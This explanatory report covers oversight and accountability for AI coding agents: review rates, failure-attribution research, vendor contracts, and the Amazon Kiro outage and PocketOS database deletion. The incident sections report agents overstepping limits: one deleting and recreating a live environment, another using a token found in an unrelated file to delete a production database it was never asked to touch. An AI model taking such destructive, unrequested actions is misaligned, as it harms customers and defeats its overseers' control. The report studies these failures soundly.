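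Of the 4,505 agent pull requests with a full 30 days of follow-up, 4.5 per cent needed a confirmed fix. The odds of a fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same repositories over the same period (95 per cent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). This is reasonable evidence that agent changes needed fixes more often in 2025, but the size of the difference is uncertain, and most changes of either kind needed no confirmed fix within 30 days.

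The same agent opened 69.6 per cent of the pull requests that fixed agent work, people opened 27.4 per cent, and other agents opened the rest. "The same agent" means the same product, such as Copilot, not necessarily the same session. These figures show only who submitted the fix. A user may have reported the bug, and a maintainer may have found its cause before asking Copilot to repair it.

It is unclear whether light review caused these problems. Across all projects, changes that later needed a fix had received slightly less review than other changes, but within a given project they had received more, probably because difficult changes attract more discussion and break more often.

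### Whether riskier changes get more attention

People might sensibly review code that handles passwords more closely than a spelling correction. Siddiq and colleagues tested whether projects do this by comparing 1,293 security-related agent pull requests with the rest of the AIDev subset. Projects merged 61.5 per cent of the security changes that reached a decision, against 77.3 per cent of the others. The median security change stayed open for almost four hours, compared with about seven minutes for other changes. Security changes also received an average of 2.5 comments, compared with 1.0 for the others, though this count appears to include comments by agents.

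Much of the difference in merge rates comes from the size of the pull requests. Siddiq and colleagues grouped pull requests by the length of their descriptions and found no significant difference in merge rates between security changes and others in the short and medium groups. In the long group, projects merged 53.4 per cent of security changes and 60.2 per cent of others, and security changes stayed open about three times as long. This is some evidence that projects are more cautious with large security changes, but description length is a crude measure of size, and a pull request can stay open for hours without anyone reading it.

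Risky changes also often get no extra caution. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) covers changes that alter both a program and the systems that deploy it, where a mistake could take down a live site. Between 43 and 56 per cent of agents' pull requests of this kind merged without external review, in a median time of under 31 minutes.

### What changed after mid-2025

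The AIDev results all describe an early period, when many projects were trying these agents for the first time and the agents were much less capable than they are now. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses longer histories from another set of public repositories. In that sample, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 towards 14 per cent by early 2026, roughly the same share as for human pull requests.

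This suggests that people began to check agents' work much as they check each other's, but that conclusion depends on who counts as a reviewer. In 40.1 per cent of agent pull requests, only the developer who had started the agent examined the change. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5 per cent. Agent work receives more independent review than human work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. For questions of oversight, it seems better not to count the developer, who may share the agent's misunderstanding of the task.

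Newer searches also cover more agents. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) looks for signs of more than 40 agents and classifies 115,771 of 336,041 merged Java pull requests, about a third, as agent-supported. However, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories up to April 2026, found that searching commits and searching pull requests reveal almost entirely different groups of agents, so a larger dataset could still miss whole ways of working.

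### What engineers say about their own review

Researchers can use surveys to ask engineers about code reading that GitHub doesn't record. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a November survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, run by LeadDev, which publishes for software managers. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so benefits if companies believe their reviewers can't keep up.

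In the survey, 47 per cent said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written, but 82 per cent said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before it was merged. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) similarly warn in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* that finding agents on both sides of a pull request in a public project doesn't show that humans were absent.

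The answers about understanding are more worrying. Only 26 per cent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Asked how well they understood such code, 58 per cent said they grasped its intent but not every detail, and 11 per cent said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 18 per cent said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the wider system. Both these answers and those in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 reviewers, are people's descriptions of their own workplaces, and nobody watched them review. Respondents have little obvious reason to understate their understanding, so the true level may be even lower.

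LeadDev also asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. About 48 per cent chose the person who requested the change, and 14 per cent the person who approved it. At the clinic, the most common answer would make the developer who assigned the task accountable, although the approval on GitHub is under a different developer's name.

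## The Who&When experiments: finding the agent that caused a failure

To repair the pipeline, an engineer needs to know which agent went wrong and at which step, a narrower question than LeadDev's about which person should answer for a faulty change. Researchers call finding this out failure attribution. It is slow to do by hand because one agent's mistake can pass through several others before anything visibly breaks. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, concludes that people cannot keep doing it manually as the logs get longer and the agents depend more on one another.

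In 2025, researchers from Pennsylvania State University, Duke University and several other institutions published Who&When, a set of labelled failures, along with experiments testing whether language models could identify the agent that caused a failure in place of people.

### The decisive error

A failed run usually contains several flaws, many of which don't affect the result. The Who&When study looked for the decisive error, which it defined as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

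In symbols, let τ be the record of a run, with Z(τ) = 1 if the run failed and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, let the run continue from there, and call the new run τ(i,t). The pair (i,t) belongs to the set of candidates, C(τ), if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0.

The decisive error (i\*, t\*) is the candidate with the smallest t, and i\* is the agent causally responsible for the failure.

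The definition applies a causal test, which several steps may pass, and then picks the earliest step that passes. Picking the earliest is a tie-breaking rule and does not follow from the causal test.

### Who labelled the logs, and how the models searched them

The dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Software assembled 126 of these systems, each for a particular task. The other was Magentic-One, a hand-designed team in which an orchestrator directs specialist agents. The tasks were general questions that call for web searches, file reading and calculation, not software projects.

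Three experts divided the logs among themselves and marked the labels they were unsure about. They then settled the doubtful cases together and checked one another's work. The whole process took more than 80 hours. They did not rerun the systems with the suspected mistakes corrected, so the labels record their judgement of what would have happened.

The study tested three ways for a language model to find the same answers. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the task and the entire log, then names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it receives the log one step at a time, decides after each step whether the decisive error has just occurred, and stops when it decides that it has. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left.

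The best results in 2025 were 53.5 per cent accuracy in naming the agent that caused the failure and 14.2 per cent in naming the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). Reading the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, while going through it step by step worked best for finding the step.

### Where attribution stands in late 2026

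Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, reran the three original methods on the same 184 logs with newer models, alongside a method of their own. This makes it possible to separate the effect of better models from the effect of better methods. These are their results with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, next to the 2025 figures:

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
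| All at once | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% |
| Deng and colleagues' method | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The method first builds a dependency graph, a map of which steps used the output of which earlier steps. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where each one got its information and how later steps used it, and has a model judge which correction would have made the run succeed. In one log, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent compared two rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. The table contained *Demon Slayer*, the film missing from the count, so the error was in the comparison at step 16, not the retrieval at step 12.

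The new method mostly improves precision. It came within three steps of the labelled error in 71.7 per cent of cases, compared with 68.5 per cent for the old all-at-once method, so an engineer who only wants to know where to start reading gains little. All three models in the comparison were Chinese, and stronger models might score higher.

Fuller logs help too. The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it was shown. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that a developer could not reliably identify the cause from such logs in at least 21 per cent of the 184 cases. They collected 220 new failures and included each agent's instructions and inputs. A model that could search the full record of these failures named the right agent 66 per cent of the time and the right step 30 per cent of the time. Without the inputs and the description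 of the system, the figures fell to 54 and 17 per cent. Companies therefore have a good reason to keep what their agents read as well as what the agents produced.

Investigators can also test a suspicion by replaying the run with the suspected step changed. This raised Chen and colleagues' step accuracy only from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent, but it comes closest to the definition, which is about what would have happened if that step had been different. However, replays can mislead. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved the state of a scripted run at 24 points and restored it. With simulated tools that failed 5 per cent of the time, the restored run diverged from the original in 9 of 24 cases, and at a 20 per cent failure rate it diverged in 20. The saved state had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers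 that determined when tools failed. Saving that position as well removed every difference. The final scores never changed, so it is unclear how often this would lead someone to blame the wrong agent.

### Planted errors are easier to find

The highest scores in the field come from failures that researchers caused on purpose. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor to the original dataset, contains 12,326 of them. Its makers replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserted an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the cases in which the error turned success into failure. The labels are therefore more reliable than those an expert assigns by reading a log.

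In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical model to rank steps by the words and word fragments they contain. It found the exact step in 90.9 per cent of the text-based failures. The same approach found the exact step in 27.1 per cent of Chen and colleagues' natural failures, after training on that data.

Some of this gap may come from longer logs and much less training data. But the model still found 86.8 per cent of the planted errors when Duan and colleagues removed the task descriptions and masked the content words, so it can hardly have relied on the content of the mistakes. Planted errors probably leave traces in the style of the text. On agent frameworks it had not seen in training, the model found 49.0 per cent of the errors overall, while always naming the last step would have found 49.4 per cent. The scores near 30 per cent are therefore a better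 guide than those near 90 for a company investigating its own failures.

### Tests on software

Some newer studies cover software. Chen and colleagues included 44 failures by SWE-Agent, a coding agent that tries to fix reported bugs in real repositories. With replay, their method identified the right component in 63.6 per cent of these failures and the right step in 34.1 per cent. However, SWE-Agent is a single agent, and the researchers treated its planning, editing and tool-use functions as separate team members.

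In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested a small trained model on 127 failed programming runs by multi-agent systems. It identified the right agent in 85.0 per cent of runs and the right step in 52.8 per cent. The labels came from an automated process described in *AgenTracer*, which replays runs and plants faults, so the warning about planted errors also applies here. On the original Who&When logs, without retraining, the model's accuracy fell to 45.7 per cent for agents and 20.1 per cent for steps. Its predictions were more useful as input to another model. When the researchers gave them to the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that model's step accuracy on Who&When rose from 22.3 to 43.5 per cent.

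The fault may also lie outside the agents, since a benchmark task can itself be defective. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a system that explains failures on a software engineering benchmark by reading logs, running code and repeating tests. Its best version scored 0.833 on a scale of agreement where 1 is perfect, while people compared with each other scored 0.929. Weaker models tended to misclassify the agent's failures as defects in the task. The result is encouraging, but sorting failures into kinds is easier than finding the step in a long log that caused one.

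None of these tests involved separate planning, coding, testing and reviewing agents working on a company's own codebase, so nobody knows how well the methods would work on a pipeline like the clinic's.

### Four agents and one missing email

Suppose the clinic company asks its agents to let patients cancel appointments online and to email the physiotherapist when they do. All four agents can see this request.

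1. The planner leaves the email out of the plan.
2. The coder builds what the plan describes.
3. The tester writes tests from the plan, and they pass.
4. The reviewer compares the code with the plan and approves it.

Physiotherapists then spend the week waiting for patients who have cancelled.

If the planner had included the email, the coder would have built it. The coder could also have noticed the omission and added the email. A tester working from the request would have written a test that failed, and a reviewer who read the request would have rejected the change. If a failed test or a rejection would have blocked the merge until the coder fixed the problem, any one of these four corrections would have prevented the failure, so all four steps pass the causal test.

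The Who&When rule picks the earliest mistake, so only the planner is responsible. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, if a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, the run is recoverable until that agent misses it. This makes the reviewer responsible, because the failure was avoidable until the reviewer gave its approval. Both rules are reasonable for repairing a pipeline, but the first would lead an engineer to work on the planner and the second to work on the reviewer.

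Studies of real coding have divided failures in other ways. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) gives each of 263 failures a main label for the earliest mistake that the evidence supports, and adds secondary labels for faulty checks and repairs. One of its categories covers behaviour that the agent had been told about but never built, much like the missing email. *LoLBench* (2026) splits each coding agent's failures into fractional units across phases such as planning, verification and repair. *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) points out that when agents reuse one another's code, different agents may introduce, pass on and run the same piece of bad code.

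Experts disagree even when they aren't given competing rules. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists marked every step they thought had helped cause a failure in 289 logs of general tasks. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2 per cent were marked by all three specialists, and 56.1 per cent were marked by just one. The paper concludes that models score badly mainly because benchmarks accept only one answer. That is probably part of the explanation, but the instructions made disagreement more likely by not asking for a single decisive step. When Chen and colleagues did ask for one, their experts agreed moderately well before any discussion.

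### Dividing the responsibility

Investigators can divide responsibility for a failure among the agents instead of choosing a single culprit. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who produced it, and the same arithmetic can be applied to a failure. Investigators correct the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and each agent's share is the fraction of orders in which its correction is the one that first prevents the failure.

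Four agents can be ordered in 24 ways (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Any single correction is enough here, so the first agent in each order always makes the difference. Each agent comes first in 6 of the 24 orders, or 25 per cent.

If the company's settings change but the agents behave as before, a failed test no longer blocks the merge. It only produces a warning, which the reviewer tends to ignore, and the reviewer can no longer see the original request. Correcting only the tester achieves nothing because the reviewer ignores the warning, and correcting only the reviewer achieves nothing because there is no warning to act on. The tester's correction therefore makes the difference only in the 2 orders that begin with the reviewer and then the tester, and the reviewer's only in the 2 that begin with the tester and then the reviewer. The planner's and the coder's corrections each make the difference in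 10 of the other 20 orders.

| Rule | Planner | Coder | Tester | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Last missed chance to recover | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Shapley share, original settings | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Shapley share, changed settings | 41.7% | 41.7% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

The Shapley share usefully reflects how the company connected its agents. But if the company added six more reviewers under the original settings, and they all approved the change too, every agent's share would drop to 10 per cent, even though the planner's work would be no better. The share also measures only the power to prevent a failure, not whose job it was to prevent it.

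In a formal account published in 2019, computer scientist Vahid Yazdanpanah and colleagues treat a group as responsible for an outcome if its members had a strategy that would have avoided it whatever everyone else did, and if no smaller part of the group could have done this alone. The Who&When test uses a weaker condition, because it corrects one step and assumes that the other agents respond sensibly.

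In the example, under the original settings, the coder could have guaranteed a good result by building the email, and either the tester or the reviewer could have guaranteed that the faulty version was never merged. The planner could not have guaranteed either outcome, because the coder might have ignored even a perfect plan. So the planner takes all the blame under the earliest-error rule, but is the only one of the four agents that is not individually responsible under this account.

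Yazdanpanah and colleagues also consider what the members of a group could know. A reviewer that sees only the plan and the code can reject the change but cannot tell that it should, so it could be sure of stopping the failure only by rejecting everything. Their account also allows a group to be blamed when none of its members is individually to blame, for example when two agents could have stopped a failure only by acting together. This seems closer to how people judge committees than any rule that has to name one agent and one step.

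### Causes outside the log

All the automated methods choose from the agents that appear in the log, and the definition limits i to agents that acted during the run. Someone at the company decided that the planner did not have to copy every requirement into the plan, and someone decided what the reviewer would read. A different decision by either of them would also have prevented the failure, but neither can be the answer because neither acted during the run.

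*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping humans in failure attribution, partly because the automated methods are still unreliable. People would be needed even if the methods were perfect. If a method correctly identifies the planner as the cause, an engineer knows which instructions to rewrite, but that doesn't settle whether the engineer who wrote those instructions, the company that ran the agents or the vendor that supplied them must answer to the physiotherapists. The answer depends on who had a duty to check the work and who had the means to do it. Both points were also disputed after Amazon's Kiro outage and the PocketOS deletion.

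## Amazon's Kiro outage and the PocketOS deletion

In each incident, a single coding agent deleted something that customers were using. Because no other agents were involved, the arguments afterwards were about the people and companies that had made the deletion possible.

### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, rents computing power to other companies, and its Cost Explorer service shows them what they are spending. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer stopped working in one of AWS's 39 geographic regions, in mainland China.

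Rosner-Uddin (2026), in *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, first reported the story in the Financial Times two months later, citing four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change the system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the working set-up behind the service, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees also said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that these changes had been made without the second person's approval that is normally required.

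Amazon publicly blamed user error, saying that an engineer's set of permissions was broader than it should have been. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon told the Financial Times that AI's involvement was a "coincidence" and that, by default, Kiro requests authorisation before acting. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* added that users configure which actions Kiro can take.

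The two sides mainly disagree about the cause. Both accept that an AI tool was involved and that an engineer had excessive permissions. Amazon's statement neither mentions nor denies the 13 hours or the deletion. Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

Amazon's argument is partly right, because an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, and narrower permissions would have prevented both deletions. But those permissions allowed Kiro to take many actions, of which deleting the environment was only one. A conventional script would have deleted it only if somebody had written that instruction. Calling AI's involvement a coincidence assumes that a person would have made the same choice as Kiro, and outsiders can't judge that because Amazon's detailed review of the incident is internal.

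Amazon's explanation also blurs the permissions that limit what an agent can do with the confirmation prompts that let a person review an action first. If Kiro requests confirmation before every action by default, excessive permissions alone don't explain the deletion. The engineer may have approved it, turned the prompts off, or agreed to something vaguer. Amazon hasn't said which, and the engineer's share of the blame depends heavily on the answer.

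The two sides also disagree about an earlier outage, which employees told the Financial Times had involved Q Developer, Amazon's older coding assistant. Amazon referred to "both instances" in its reply to the newspaper and said the earlier one had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its public statement, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The two replies are compatible if something went wrong but customers never noticed.

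Later reports added errors. Reuters put both outages in December, although the Financial Times had not, and Tech Brew (2026) wrote that Kiro "took down AWS", when only one service in one region had failed.

### What would a senior sign-off add?

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app went down for about six hours. The company blamed a faulty software deployment, then examined recent outages at a weekly engineering meeting. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Fortune (2026) reports that the newspaper saw two versions of the note, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

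Amazon replied that only one of the outages discussed had involved AI tools, and none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This reply does not refute the note, because Amazon was describing outages from a single week, while the note, as Fortune reports it, described a pattern going back to the third quarter.

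According to the newspaper's paraphrase, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell also wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers required more senior engineers to sign off any AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Both could be true if Treadwell was describing an existing practice or a proposal that Amazon never adopted. The report is decent evidence that he wrote something of the kind, but weak evidence that engineers ever had to follow a new rule. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* nevertheless presents the extra senior reviews as established fact.

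Whether or not the rule existed, many companies might consider one like it. Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, argues that senior review makes up for a gap in understanding only if the reviewer's knowledge of the system is up to date. In one of Ginac's invented examples, an engineer designed the safeguard that stops a payment service from charging customers twice. Over six months, she approves a series of generated changes, all of which pass their tests. One change gives each payment retry a new identifying key, so the safeguard treats the retry as a new payment. Although she reviewed every change, her knowledge of the system is out of date, so when customers report duplicate charges, she goes straight to her safeguard and finds it working exactly as she intended.

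Ginac offers this as a framework, not a tested finding, but it helps show what a sign-off could have done at Amazon. In the wiki case, a senior engineer who saw only the final change would have had no sign that the engineer's decision rested on an old page. They could have caught the mistake only by already knowing that the advice was wrong, or by asking where it came from. In the Kiro case, there may have been no final change to review, since the damage came from an action on a running system.

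The peer review that Amazon did adopt comes at a more useful time, before someone gets access to production. But a reviewer who sees only the access request, and not what the agent plans to do, can only judge whether the person is generally trustworthy. Ginac suggests a more demanding check for risky changes, in which the engineer responsible must explain what the change would do in a specified failure. Before the December outage, someone might have asked what customers would see while Kiro was rebuilding the environment. That question takes a few minutes and doesn't require anyone to read every line.

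A sign-off always adds another name to the record, but if the senior engineer has neither the time nor the information to judge the change, its main effect is to give an inquiry someone more senior to blame. Senior engineers may well be short of time. Engineers told the Financial Times that their units were handling more urgent incidents each day because of job cuts, although Amazon disputes that the cuts led to more outages.

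### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate set-up for trying out changes. The founder, Crane, described what happened the next day in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

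The agent ran into mismatched login credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It needed an API token, a kind of password that lets software send commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It sent a single command, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, and Crane wrote that its backups were deleted too.

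On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Companies that had signed up during those three months were still being billed for accounts that no longer existed in the database.

Railway recovered the data within days, but accounts that rely only on Crane's post describe a permanent loss, because the post says that after more than 30 hours Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report, says that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both confirmed the recovery and said it took about 30 minutes once they were in contact. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your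 database. Guardrails fix that*, also says the customer has all its data back. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in its interface. The lasting damage was much smaller than Crane feared, but the rental companies still spent a weekend without their records.

### How the agent got the token

Crane says that PocketOS created the token to manage web domains, and that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete production data. He also says that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab disagrees, writing that Railway offered narrower tokens, including some for a single project or environment, and that PocketOS's had the broadest access available. But he concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest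 route gave more access than the work required. PocketOS could probably have created a narrower token, but Railway's process made it easy to grant too much access by accident.

Railway's defaults also mattered because a customer who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion requested by software took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to these requests. The delay is a better safeguard than a warning to the agent because it would have worked whatever the agent believed it was doing.

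Information Age reports that when critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." That distinction is weak, because an agent that runs commands with a person's permissions can often read whatever that person can, so leaving a token in a file gives the agent access to it in practice. According to a reply about a different deletion in the Cursor forum thread *Critical incident*, Cursor's protection for outside files doesn't cover terminal commands. If a user has switched on Auto-Run, the agent also runs destructive commands without asking. Crane's post doesn't mention whether PocketOS had Auto-Run on, so it is unclear whether anyone had a chance to refuse the command.

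Crane gives a lot of weight to what he calls the agent's confession. When he asked why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That may be true, but a language model can write a fitting apology from the conversation alone, whether or not the apology describes what led to the action. The safety rule it quoted was also narrower than the confession implies. It forbade destructive commands in git, the tool that tracks versions of code, and these do not include deleting a storage volume.

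The command and the systems' logs are stronger evidence. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which analyses the incident as an insurer might, recommends keeping matching records of the prompt, the agent's plan, its actions, the credentials it used and the state of the backups.

ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment and printed no reply from either. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) also notes that neither had addressed its part in the deletion. The public account therefore comes from Crane and Railway, who each had a reason to emphasise the other's mistakes. Cooper, for example, described the agent as the customer's by calling it a "rogue customer AI".

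### Who had control, and of what

The people and companies involved each controlled a different part of what happened:

| Question | Kiro outage | PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the action? | Kiro, according to the Financial Times's sources | The Cursor agent, which nobody had asked to delete anything |
| Who granted access? | Whoever at Amazon set the engineer's permissions, and the engineers who let Kiro use them | PocketOS, which stored the token, and Railway, which issued it with full powers |
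| Who designed the defaults? | Amazon, for both Kiro and the production systems | Cursor for confirmation prompts, Railway for tokens and deletions, Anthropic for the model's behaviour |
| Who set the incentives? | Amazon's management | PocketOS, and vendors promoting agents for this kind of work |
| Who could have stopped it in time? | The engineer, if Kiro asked first, or a second approver | Someone at PocketOS, if Cursor asked first, or Railway, by delaying the deletion |

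Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the company wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking who did. Ginac cites a Reuters report on a memo from November 2025, a month before the outage, in which two senior vice-presidents made Kiro the recommended tool and closed off support for outside alternatives. The target and the memo made using Kiro expected, though neither told engineers to let it work on a live system unsupervised. At PocketOS the pressure was more ordinary. Crane told ABC News that everyone was using these tools and "moving at lightning speed", and that he had thought his company was protected.

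Under one simple rule, whoever grants an agent access is responsible for how the agent uses it. genxjamerican (2026), in *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be*, takes roughly this view of PocketOS, arguing that Crane rightly holds his vendors accountable but leaves himself out. The rule is practical because it identifies a person who can be questioned and gives that person a reason to restrict an agent before anything goes wrong.

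The rule also fits Crane fairly well. He ran the company and could have insisted on keeping a copy of the data outside Railway. He had a good deal of control, so he doesn't fit the idea of a moral crumple zone, which requires someone with little. But the rule goes too far if it holds him responsible for powers he didn't know the token had. It is fair to hold him responsible for leaving the token within an agent's reach, and Railway for letting a token he wanted for web domains erase a production database in one step.

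The engineer at Amazon is closer to Elish's description. Amazon made the agent, encouraged its staff to use it, and ran the systems that controlled access. Calling the outage "user error" blames the one participant who was not setting company policy. Amazon said the engineer's permissions were "broader than expected", which suggests the engineer may not have known about them either. In its March statement, Amazon came closer to sharing the blame when it conceded that "our systems" had let a user error have a wider impact than it should have.

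Still, the only evidence for a crumple zone at Amazon is the company's public explanation of the outage. Neither its statements nor the Financial Times's reports mention any punishment, and the remedy Amazon announced was a change of process. The engineer may also have been careless. One senior AWS employee said engineers had let the AI resolve a problem "without intervention", and called the outages "entirely foreseeable". If the engineer knowingly turned off Kiro's prompts on a live system, much of the blame would be fair.

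The access rule works better when it applies to everyone who granted access, including the administrator who set the permissions and the vendor that issued the token. But granting access does not authorise every possible use of it. By Crane's account, the agent at PocketOS had a routine task in staging, and nobody had asked it to delete anything. Someone who gives an agent a task and a login may therefore have authorised much less than the agent goes on to do, and their responsibility should depend partly on whether they could have foreseen that it would go further.

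The car rental companies had chosen PocketOS, but they had not given any agent access, and most of them probably did not know that a coding agent could reach their bookings. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. Whether anyone owes the rental companies money for that weekend depends on how much liability the vendors' contracts disclaim and how much the law lets them disclaim.

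## Vendor terms and product manuals: who must check the output

PocketOS's agent ran in Cursor, whose *Terms of Service* let customers recover little after a loss like that. As far as the law allows, they exclude compensation for lost profits and cap everything else at $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is greater. A customer paying $40 a month could recover at most $240. It is unclear whether PocketOS was on these terms or had a separate business agreement.

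Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents from nine providers of AI coding tools, as they stood on 12 February 2026. Providers usually give users whatever rights they have in the output and make users responsible for its correctness and legality. OpenAI, for example, tells users that they "own the Output" but must evaluate its accuracy. Anthropic also assigns its outputs to users, who use them at their own risk. Treude quotes nothing from the only AWS document, a service level agreement from 2023, so the evidence comes from the other eight providers.

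The providers differ more in the indemnities they ask of users, which are promises to cover the provider's losses from certain claims. Replit asks users to cover any loss it suffers because of their use of the platform. JetBrains asks them to cover claims about their inputs and outputs. Cursor's indemnity is narrower and applies to misuse, breaches of the terms or the law, and claims that a user's input infringed someone's rights. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its liability at the greater of $100 and an amount based on what the user paid.

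Some vendors also protect customers, with conditions. OpenAI indemnifies enterprise customers against certain claims about output, unless they disabled or ignored its citation, filtering or safety features. Under its *Master Services Agreement*, which replaces the ordinary terms for companies that have one, Cursor promises to defend a customer if a suggestion infringes someone's intellectual property. This does not apply if the customer turned off content filters or should have known that the suggestion was likely to infringe. The promise covers copied code but not faulty code, so it would not help a company whose agent had deleted a database.

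Treude thinks this division of responsibility makes sense when a person closely supervises an assistant, but less so as agents plan and carry out larger changes themselves. A developer who accepts a suggested line has at least had a chance to read it. With an agent, that chance depends on the product's design and settings, which the contracts barely mention.

### Nine events and five questions

Farrag and Saber, who compared the contracts with the product manuals, archived 121 items, 107 of them distinct documents, up to 16 August 2026. These covered the manuals for GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, GitHub's controls on changes, and 18 policy documents from seven providers. The nine events they studied were assigning a task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening a pull request, running checks, reviewing, approving, merging and deploying. For each event,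 they looked for answers to five questions. These are the answers for the approval of a Copilot pull request:

| Dimension | Question | Answer for Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who may do this? | Neither the agent nor the person who assigned the task |
| Execution | Who did it, and under which identity? | A different person, under their own account |
| Verification | Is a check compulsory, and who performs it? | A person, where the repository requires approvals |
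| Consequence | Does the vendor or the user bear responsibility for the output? | The user |
| Record | What evidence remains? | An entry showing that someone submitted a review |

The manuals answer most of these questions, but the contracts hardly address the events. Farrag and Saber searched the 18 policy documents for words naming each event. Five events, including review and merge, never came up. Words for the other four appeared 70 times, always in some other sense, such as "approval" of a transfer of the contract. Most of the contracts require customers to check output, but don't specify whether to do so at the plan, the pull request or the deployment.

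GitHub's audit log also shows only that someone submitted a review, not whether the review approved the change or just commented on it. The pull request itself does show each reviewer's verdict, which is how researchers could collect thousands of verdicts for AIDev. Farrag and Saber therefore go too far when they conclude that seven months after a merge, when the log entry has expired, nobody could tell from the published record who had endorsed the change.

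### Compulsory checks and human checks

Farrag and Saber began by placing oversight on a single scale, as many governance frameworks do, but found a Cursor product that didn't fit it, because the check was compulsory and an agent performed it. They replaced the scale with a grid that separates the two properties:

| | A person performs the check | Software performs the check |
|---|---|---|
| **Compulsory** | GitHub holds back automated workflows on Copilot's code until someone with write access clicks a button | Cursor's approval agent refuses to approve a pull request above a chosen risk level |
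| **Optional** | Claude Code's manual advises people to review changes before merging | Cursor's Bugbot reviews pull requests and flags bugs, but doesn't block them |

The grid is useful because either box in the top row can satisfy a company's policy of "mandatory review", but some mechanisms don't fit neatly into one box. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks certain actions until a person retries them by hand. Farrag and Saber count this as a human check because a person has to lift the block, but a model decides which actions the person is told about.

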